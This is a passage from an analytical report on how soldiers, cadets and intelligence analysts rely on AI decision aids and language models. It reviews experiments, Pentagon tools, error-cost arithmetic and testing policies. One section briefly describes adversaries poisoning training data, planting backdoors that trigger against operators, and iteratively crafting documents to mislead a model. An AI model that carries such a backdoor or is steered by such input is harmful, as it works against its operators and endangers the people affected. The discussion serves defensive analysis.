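An aid that was right 55% of the time would have helped the cadets a little and harmed the civilians. These estimates assume that exactly half the advice was right. The gains are especially uncertain because they depend on only about 29 switches by cadets and 78 by civilians.

#### Whether military training made the difference

The researchers randomly assigned the advice but could not randomly assign people to West Point, so the gap between cadets and civilians may have causes other than military training.

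Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and instruction in AI protected the cadets, though they say they can't prove it. Their statistical model gives this explanation little support. Across the two groups, people who knew more about AI or had more experience with it were no less likely to follow wrong advice, after allowing for the difference between cadets and civilians. Attitudes toward AI made no clear difference either. If lessons about AI were responsible, one would expect people who knew more about it to follow wrong advice somewhat less often, although the researchers' questions measured knowledge only crudely.

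Skill at the task may be a better explanation. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend an answer. Practice scores did not predict over-reliance in the statistical model, but five practice rounds are a poor measure of ability. Motivation may also have mattered, since the cadets were responding to a request from their course director and expected to use such systems in their careers.

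The groups also answered three years apart. The public took the survey in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter because recognizing an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the first answer, but how readily people believe advice from an AI may well have changed since 2022. The cadets were American and 72% were men, while the public came from nine countries and 43% were men.

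Even if the gap is due to West Point, it may not extend to the rest of the military. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants, officers from other services, and mid-career and late-career officers.

#### The nine-country survey

Horowitz and Kahn's original survey of 9,000 adults, published in 2024, used the same aircraft task and a similar index of people's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. People with the least experience were slightly averse to AI advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency leveled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

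This pattern implies that a short introduction to AI might make people more prone to over-reliance before further learning helps. It is a weak basis for planning training, however, because the researchers compared people who already differed and did not train anyone. The survey also had few experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of its knowledge questions correctly. Among the cadets, 33 of 236 did.

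### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The aircraft task had low stakes and a checkable answer. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, studied Israeli military personnel in a setting much closer to combat, using a detailed replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. According to its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 people took part in two experiments. The abstract doesn't describe the aid as a language model. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially if a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. Adding features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

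Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. It is almost certainly the same study as the one in the abstract, because the findings match so closely. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when collateral damage would be high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of over-reliance, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

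Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, found that many of his participants were more reluctant to act on the AI system's information than on a colleague's. He writes that legal and ethical scholars often expect officers to approve whatever an AI recommends, but rarely have evidence for this.

But the experiment compared approval rates for human and AI recommendations, and a lower rate for the AI doesn't show that people used it well. Suppose officers approve 70% of badly founded strikes proposed by human analysts and 60% of equally bad ones proposed by an AI. They trust the AI less, yet they still approve most of its bad recommendations. To measure over-reliance as a failure of judgment, researchers need to know which strikes should have gone ahead. Neither Shereshevsky's account nor the abstract mentions such a ground truth, and people may reasonably disagree about whether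 a given strike is justified.

For the same reason, preferring human intelligence may not have been a mistake. An officer can ask a human analyst how he knows something and hold him responsible afterwards. The project page *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* mentions gaps in accountability as one possible reason for relying on people. If the added detail let participants check the system's recommendations, closing the gap in preference was probably an improvement. If it only made the recommendations look better supported, participants may have become more willing to approve bad strikes as well as good ones.

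#### One decision and fifty a day

Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about deference. In his illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 legitimate targets a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day. He argues that armed forces could now carry out lawful strikes on a far larger scale, and he presents this as theory, not as an experimental finding.

The number of decisions could also affect how carefully people check. An officer who hesitates over a single simulated strike might not hesitate over the fortieth real one that day. The student pilots in the 2005 drone simulation caught every failure when they had little else to do, but missed many under a heavy workload. The published descriptions of the Israeli experiments don't mention a similar workload test.

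Rules can matter as much as individual judgment. The Israeli military has used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to review its targets were probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. An officer who follows such a rule may approve a wrong recommendation without any personal bias toward machines. Experiments on individuals can't detect that kind of error, so Kahn and colleagues suggest testing teams.

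### How the West Point and Israeli results fit together

Cadets followed AI and human advice at almost the same rate, while Israeli personnel favored the human source. Both results could be right, because errors had different consequences in the two tasks. Aversion to AI advice in the Israeli study was strongest when many civilians might be harmed, whereas nobody is harmed if a cadet mislabels a picture of an aircraft. If aversion grows with the stakes, tasks like the cadets' should show little of it.

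The cadets could also check the answer themselves, since the wings and tail were visible. People who can check an answer have less need to consider its source. Intelligence about a possible target usually can't be checked this way, so the source's reputation matters more.

Kahn and colleagues' main finding at West Point was that cadets accepted less wrong advice than civilians did. That is compatible with cadets accepting some wrong advice, and with Israeli officers trusting AI less than they trust their colleagues.

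In one study, a line about testing nearly doubled the cadets' switching. In the other, detail about the intelligence removed the Israeli participants' preference for human officers. The people who describe a system to its users may therefore have considerable influence over how much those users rely on it.

### Soldiers using a language model for intelligence analysis

Most of an intelligence analyst's work is reading reports and writing assessments, which neither of these experiments involved. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested a German program called deepCOM as an aid to this work. Its search function uses a language model to answer questions in full sentences with references to its sources, and its summary function condenses each paragraph of a report to one sentence. A third function, which isn't generative, highlights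 names, places, dates and organizations.

The participants were 30 active-duty soldiers from a master's program in intelligence and security studies. One was excluded from the analysis for technical reasons. The researchers had randomly assigned 14 of the others to use deepCOM's AI functions and 15 to use the same interface with an ordinary keyword search. The soldiers were aged 20 to 33, and the researchers did not consider them experts in military analysis.

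The case was the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed at least 86 people. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped sarin. Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of the gas. Participants had 50 news articles, some in Russian, Arabic, Persian or French. All contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were useful, and another third had nothing to do with the attack.

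Each soldier had 25 minutes to answer a commander's questions in brief points, citing at least one source for each. They then had five minutes to rate how likely various statements were, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", and how confident they were in their judgments. The scales came from NATO's guidance on intelligence.

#### Experienced analysts as the ground truth

Seven experienced military analysts supplied the correct answers. They worked on the same case with the keyword search and no time limit, and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. Participants earned marks for matching points in a catalog built from the experts' answers. For the likelihood ratings, the researchers measured how far each participant's ratings were from the experts' average.

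This standard measures agreement with experienced colleagues, who may be wrong. These experts read the same 50 articles as everyone else, so if the articles misled them, a soldier who reached the correct answer another way would lose marks. The standard is more reliable for facts reported in the articles, such as the weapons used in the American response, than for judgments about whose account to believe.

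#### What deepCOM improved

| Type of question | Average score with AI functions | Average score with keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Longer factual answers | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Answers that required an argument | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Total | 18.2 | 11.5 |

Soldiers with the AI functions scored 59% higher than those without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. On the scale that Vaccaro and colleagues used in their meta-analyses, the effect is about 1.0, twice the average gain for people using generative AI. But the plausible range is about 0.3 to 1.8, and small experiments tend to report larger gains.

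Nitzl and colleagues conclude that deepCOM helps mainly with direct factual questions, and that its value falls as information becomes more complex and ambiguous. The evidence for that is weak. Soldiers with the tool also scored higher on all three sets of questions that required an argument, but with only 29 soldiers in the experiment, those differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment can't show whether deepCOM helps less with judgment or whether the sample was too small to detect the help.

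The time limit may also explain some of the gain. Both groups answered fewer of the later questions as their 25 minutes ran out. A soldier who finds sources faster can answer more questions and earn more marks without reasoning any better about each one.

The likelihood ratings are closer to a judgment task. On the five-step scale, soldiers with deepCOM were on average 0.85 steps from the experts, and the others were 1.04 steps away. The difference is small, and chance would produce one that large about one time in 21. It was clear on only two of the six groups of statements. One statement was that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of them, which almost all the experts considered "highly unlikely". Most soldiers with the AI functions agreed, while the others on average called it only "unlikely".

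The soldiers who used AI did better than those who didn't, but were no more confident in their judgments. In several of the studies with physicians and the public, people became more confident after consulting a model, sometimes even when it was wrong. Nitzl and colleagues suspect the time limit made the soldiers cautious, because both groups knew there were articles they hadn't read. The experts, who had no time limit, were more confident than either group.

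#### Trust and errors in the tool

After the experiment, the 14 soldiers with the AI functions rated the summaries most useful for analysis, at 4.2 out of 5, and gave the search 3.4. They also thought the tool could speed up analysis. The experiment didn't measure speed, since everyone had the same 30 minutes. Nitzl and colleagues point to the experts' 3 hours and 49 minutes as a sign that AI could save time, but the experts had no deadline and gave much fuller answers.

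The function that highlighted names got a lower rating. Three soldiers had planned to use it to find relevant articles but gave up because it made mistakes such as labeling people as places. These mistakes were easy to see, but a false statement in a fluent summary is harder to notice. The researchers found that with some settings, the summaries included information from the model's training that wasn't in the article. An analyst who copied that information into a report would be citing the article for something it didn't contain.

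The model may also have had an unfair advantage. The task was set a few days after the attack, when the facts were still in dispute, but the language model was built years afterwards and had probably learned in training what investigators and journalists later established. It would have no such knowledge of an event that happened yesterday, which is the kind commanders usually ask about.

The researchers did not compare the soldiers' scores with deepCOM's own answers, so the experiment shows augmentation but can't show synergy. They also did not plant errors in the tool's output, so the experiment can't show how often the soldiers accepted something false. One of the four researchers also worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and participants did the task on their own computers at a time they chose. A supervised trial by an independent team would be a useful check.

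## What the findings imply for military analysts

None of the trials described so far gave working intelligence analysts a current language model and then checked their assessments against what later proved true. The German deepCOM experiment came closest, but its 29 soldiers weren't experienced analysts. Any conclusion about analysts therefore has to extrapolate from studies of consultants, physicians and others. Measurements support some parts of that extrapolation, but other parts rely only on similarities between analysts and the people studied.

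### Tools that analysts now use

US military personnel can use GenAI.mil, a Pentagon web portal, for unclassified work. It already offered Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that the Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. More than 2 million people used the portal in one week in September, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, though most of them are not analysts.

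Analysts who work with classified intelligence are more likely to encounter a language model in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

The CIA has a tool called OSIRIS that summarizes open sources and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an intelligence report, and check drafts against the agency's standards for sound analysis. He said AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", according to Defense One's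 *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). But drafting a key judgment means drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence, so it is a judgment task even if an analyst edits the result. Ellis also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement, a detail Defense One does not report.

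### From the civilian trials to the analyst

The case for expecting both help and harm has six steps:

1. Professionals usually do better with a language model on tasks that the model does well. Trials with consultants, physicians and law students measured this, and the German soldiers also found more facts with their tool.
2. Professionals often follow a model's advice when it is wrong. The evidence is strongest for radiologists, physicians and consultants. West Point cadets did so too, though seldom.
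3. Users are poor at predicting where a model will fail. Most of the direct evidence comes from members of the public, and the evidence on professionals is thinner.
4. Models released in 2026 still fail at some judgment tasks that experts do well. The business questions in EuroExec support this, although their authors selected them to be hard for models.
5. An analyst's work includes tasks of both kinds. This is an inference.
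6. Analysts respond to a model's advice much as other professionals do. This is also an inference.

If all six hold, a language model will improve most of an analyst's work but make a minority of it worse, and she will have trouble telling which is which.

The fifth step is plausible because analysts' work varies so much. Searching a file, translating a report and condensing 50 articles resemble tasks on which models have helped. Deciding whether a source is lying resembles the brand case, in which GPT-4 missed what the interviews implied. But none of the studies counted how many of an analyst's tasks models would help with, and resemblance is a poor guide because models can do well on one task and badly on another that seems similar.

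The sixth step could be wrong in either direction. Analysts know their subject, and subject knowledge was the most consistent protection against wrong advice in the medical studies. But the experts in those studies could compare the advice with an image or a patient's record. An analyst often has only fragments of information, and so has less to check the advice against.

### Why the problem may be worse for analysts

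#### Answers that come late or never

A physician can often learn within days whether a diagnosis was right, but an analyst who judges that a neighboring state is unlikely to attack within six months may have to wait six months to find out, and one who explains why a general lost his post may never know. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, says the questions worth an analyst's time are fundamentally uncertain and the evidence is incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory.

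An outcome can also mislead. If a warning persuades commanders to reinforce a border and no attack follows, the analyst can't tell whether the warning was mistaken or the reinforcement deterred the attack.

#### Adversaries who deceive

Military analysts routinely face adversaries who try to deceive them, whereas the only people trying to mislead physicians in the clinical trials were the researchers who planted errors. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University lists deception, along with uneven sensor coverage, among the causes of skewed military data. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, also describes attacks on the model itself. An adversary might corrupt its training data, or tamper with the model so that it behaves normally in tests but works against its operators when a particular trigger appears. The memo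 reports that researchers have observed such failures in experiments, but it cites no cases from war.

A simpler attack needs no access to the military's systems. The researchers kept revising their tasks until GPT-4 got the brand case wrong. Anyone with an account on a commercial model could likewise test and rewrite false documents until the model draws the wrong conclusion. It is unknown whether such documents would also mislead a model that the Pentagon has adapted for its own use.

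#### New situations

CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that data on combat are scarce. In such settings, traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable because they draw on a richer understanding of the context. Commanders also need analysts most when something unfamiliar happens, so the tasks outside a model's frontier may include some of the most important ones. This is an inference that no experiment has tested.

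#### Short time

US officials say Maven helped identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in Iran during the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of 2026, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. That is about one target every three minutes. The figure shows how fast staff as a whole had to check the system's output, but not how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked in parallel.

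The tools can appear just as quickly. In an interview reported in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, an official at the command that moves US troops and cargo said his specialists had 24 hours to deliver a working prototype for each problem. About half of the roughly 33 tools they built are still in use, including one that summarizes State Department cables that might affect the command's work. A day is hardly enough time to learn how often such a tool leaves out an important cable.

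Short deadlines also make assistance more valuable, which may explain part of the German soldiers' gain from deepCOM.

#### Models that change

An analyst may learn a model's weaknesses and then lose access to it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Anthropic's Claude was reportedly part of Maven. Defense One reports that Anthropic declined to ease restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary then labeled its products a supply-chain risk, and the president ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic within weeks. The change resulted from a dispute over terms of use, regardless of how well analysts knew the old model.

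### Air defense as a contrast

Armed forces have relied on automated advice for decades, and in some fields they have good reason to. The Patriot and Aegis air-defense systems, which date from the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators activate that mode (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Air defense is a narrow problem, because radar can measure an approaching object's speed, height and direction, and physics limits what the object can do next. Engineers can specify the conditions the system should handle, fly test targets inside and outside them, and record where it starts to fail.

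CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which researchers lack accurate models and direct observations. No one can test on a range whether a brigade commander will obey an order to retreat. A language model will still answer that question as readily as it summarizes a report, and its interface does not show where its answers stop being reliable.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. Established methods require limits on a system's behavior that are tight enough for a sample of tests to represent the rest, though testers need not list every possible behavior in advance. Richard and colleagues argue that AI agents make this condition harder to meet because they choose their own sources and tools. An agent that stores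 memories may also differ from the one that testers examined a week earlier, even if nobody has announced a change. The researchers cite the Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence systems continuously and present options to commanders. The review excludes chatbots that keep no memory between requests, which are easier to test.

Testing can justify much trust in a machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. But testing the machine alone isn't enough, because a crew can still reject a correct output, as Kahn and her co-authors say happened aboard the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes.

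### Why the problem may be milder

Intelligence organizations review their work more thoroughly than most offices. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* says that Sherman Kent, Richards Heuer and others designed modern analytic methods during the Cold War because they knew that analysts are as prone to bias as anyone. An editor who asks what evidence supports a conclusion, or a colleague who must argue the opposite case, may catch a model's mistake that the analyst missed.

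The consultant experiment is a reason for caution, since reviewers who didn't know the answer gave high marks to wrong notes written with GPT-4. Review works best if the reviewer goes back to the evidence. Review would also be less useful if the same model both drafted key judgments and checked drafts against the agency's standards, which Ellis's description of the CIA's future tools leaves possible. A model that overlooked a detail while drafting may well overlook it again while checking.

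Kahn argues that armed forces may be able to manage AI better than businesses can, because they set doctrine, test equipment and train users rigorously. So far, the trials support training analysts in their subject more than giving them courses about AI.

Analysts also draw on several sources, so if a model misreads an intercepted message, a satellite image may contradict its reading. This protects an analyst who looks at both the message and the image herself. If she instead reads a model's summary of both, she may think two sources agree when she has only one system's account of them.

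### A worked example

How much these considerations matter depends on the mix of tasks. As an invented example, suppose an analyst makes 100 judgments, 90 inside a model's frontier and 10 outside it. Assistance raises her accuracy by 8 percentage points on the inside tasks and lowers it by 25 on the outside ones. She gains 90 × 0.08 = 7.2 correct answers and loses 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, a net gain of 4.7. This calculation has the same form as the break-even formula but groups judgments by type of task, so the 8-point gain already accounts for the model's occasional mistakes on tasks it usually does well.

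Now suppose an error on an outside task does *w* times as much damage as one on an inside task. The net benefit becomes 7.2 − 2.5 × *w*, which reaches zero when *w* is 2.88. Above that value, the assistance does more harm than good, even though the analyst still gets more answers right.

The result depends heavily on the share of tasks outside the frontier:

| Tasks outside the frontier | Net change in correct answers per 100 | Cost ratio at which the benefit disappears |
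|---|---|---|
| 5 | +6.4 | 6.1 |
| 10 | +4.7 | 2.9 |
| 20 | +1.4 | 1.3 |
| 25 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

A successful deception campaign or an unfamiliar war could move an analyst down this table without any change in the model.

She would probably not notice the problem from experience. If she eventually learned the truth about one in five of her judgments, then with 10 tasks outside the frontier she would see an average of 1.4 extra successes and 0.5 extra failures from the model. She would have little chance of noticing either, since she can't know which answers she would have reached alone. If anything, she would conclude that the model helps. She would be correct by a count of right answers, but that count leaves out how much harm each mistake did.

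### The cost of refusing good advice

An error outside the frontier could plausibly be three or more times as harmful as one inside it if the outside tasks include warnings of surprise attack. But the ratio could also be below 1, because routine work inside the frontier includes checking whether a building is on a list of hospitals, and an error there can kill as many people as a misjudged enemy plan. An organization that bans language models because of the 10 bad cases gives up 7.2 correct answers in every 100 to avoid 2.5 wrong ones.

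People make terrible mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. They add that mistakes and missed opportunities persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. A fair comparison is between an assisted analyst and an unassisted one with the same deadline, not an ideal analyst with unlimited time.

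Delay can also lead to deaths. CIA director John Ratcliffe argues against waiting in DiMolfetta (2026), *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*: "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech." Officials report large time savings. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain says an agent cut one cybersecurity process from 100 hours to 15. The captain leads the team that built the agent, and the figure measures speed, not accuracy. Analysts' judgments should improve if they spend the saved hours checking sources, but they may check less than before if commanders respond by asking for more assessments.

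In some settings, under-reliance is at least as well documented as over-reliance. In the kidney trial, for example, physicians did not adopt many of GPT-5's correct diagnoses. An analyst who dismisses a correct warning because a machine produced it makes the same kind of error, with worse consequences.

### Comparing the policies

The numbers in the worked example can also be used to compare rules for using a model. The table adds two invented assumptions. One is that judging first cuts the gain on inside tasks from 8 points to 6 and the loss on outside tasks from 25 to 15. The other is that testing by task type keeps the model away from half the outside tasks, but also, by mistake, from a tenth of the inside ones.

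| Policy | Net benefit if all errors cost the same | Net benefit if outside errors cost three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| No use | 0 | 0 |
| Free use | +4.7 | −0.3 |
| Judging before consulting | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| Use only on task types that passed a test | +5.2 | +2.7 |

The ranking of the policies depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Free use is better than judging first until an outside error is 1.8 times as harmful as an inside one.

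Some of the policies have better evidence behind them than others. No trial supports banning language models across all of a profession's work, because the trials that found harm focused on cases where the advice was wrong. A ban may also be hard to enforce, since some software developers in METR's second trial did not want to work without AI.

Free use has the most evidence in its favor, since most of the trials tested something close to it and found gains on average. They also recorded harms from it. Most of them counted every error equally, so their averages are a reasonable guide for searching and summarizing but a poor one for judgments where a single mistake can start a battle.

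#### Judging before consulting

Trials suggest that people who commit to an answer before seeing advice defer to it less, which helps only when the advice is wrong. Whether or not those results hold, analysts who write down a conclusion and a probability before opening the model leave a dated record of what they thought unaided. Once the outcome is known, their organization can score the first and revised judgments and learn whether the model helped.

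#### A parallel analyst without the model

Another policy is to give the same question to a second analyst who works without the model. None of the trials tested this, but in the brand case about 84% of unassisted consultants chose the right brand. If consultants made mistakes independently, an unassisted colleague would have been right about five times in six when a consultant using GPT-4 was wrong. The real rate would probably be lower, because a case that confuses one person often confuses another.

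A reviewer who settled the disagreement by picking the better-written note would often pick the wrong one, because GPT-4 made even incorrect notes more persuasive. The disagreement is more useful as a reason to recheck the evidence.

A second analyst gives less protection against error when both analysts consult the same model, because the model can push them in the same direction, as the biased assistant did in the forecasting experiment.

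Parallel work doubles the labor, so an organization would have to reserve it for the most consequential questions and a random sample of the rest. If 30 analysts each make 100 judgments a year, a one-in-ten sample would produce 300 comparisons. The sample would also give analysts regular practice without the tool, which matters if skills decline with disuse, as the contested study of endoscopists suggests.

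#### Test cases for each type of task

An organization could also test a model on past cases with known answers, separately for each type of task, and tell analysts where it did well. The closest evidence for this is the second trial in Pakistan, in which physicians did better when they saw accuracy ratings alongside ChatGPT's advice. Those ratings covered individual cases as well as general performance, so this evidence is indirect.

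CSET similarly recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their staff may use a decision-support system, that operators train and qualify on it, and that units renew their certification regularly. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper from an academic conference on AI ethics, presented an earlier version of this framework. CSET also recommends that each unit designate an officer to record errors and harms. These records are worth keeping, but they include only the errors that somebody noticed, which are a small share of all errors if most outcomes stay unknown.

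Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover systems that analyze intelligence or recommend targets, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. They want it to require careful human review of every AI-generated target. The trials show that such a rule would not be enough, because almost every expert who followed wrong advice was free to review and reject it. Kahn also warns that placing a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security.

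### What test cases can show

A test with known answers is the most direct way to find the frontier, but its size limits what it can establish. Suppose a model answers 60 test cases of one type without a mistake. A model with a true error rate of 5% would do this with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. By the usual standard of one chance in twenty, the result only just rules out an error rate of 5%, and 4% remains quite possible. In general, *n* cases without an error are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such cases. A single mistake in 60 raises the upper limit to nearly 8%.

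These figures apply separately to each type of task. If the 60 cases covered ten types, with six of each, the error rate on any one type could be as high as 39% even after a perfect score. Testing ten types properly would take 600 cases, 60 of each, and the test would have to be repeated for each new model.

The arithmetic also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. That assumption fails when an adversary deliberately chooses which documents an analyst will find, or when a crisis is unlike any on file. A model that made no errors in 300 test cases on past troop movements may still fail the first time a country disguises an invasion as a disaster-relief exercise.

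Testing with old cases has another problem: their outcomes may be in the language model's training data, as the outcome of the 2017 gas attack probably was for deepCOM's model. Better test cases would be events that happened after the training data end, secret cases that never became public, or forecasts that come due within weeks. An organization can also write new forecasts every month.

Such tests usually score the model alone, so measuring how often analysts accept its errors would still require a trial with planted errors. Outsiders would also need access to the results. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, found that because of security rules, few evaluations of AI systems that plan military operations are public, which makes it hard to judge how mature these systems are.

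Richard and colleagues conclude that broad assurances about military agents go beyond the evidence, but that narrower ones are possible if testing methods mature. For example, testers could vouch for a system within a bounded mission and measure how much its results vary from one run to the next. They suggest that evidence should come with stated conditions under which it expires, and that a named person should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. For an analyst's language model, those conditions could include a new model version, a new region or language, and signs that an adversary has changed its methods of deception.
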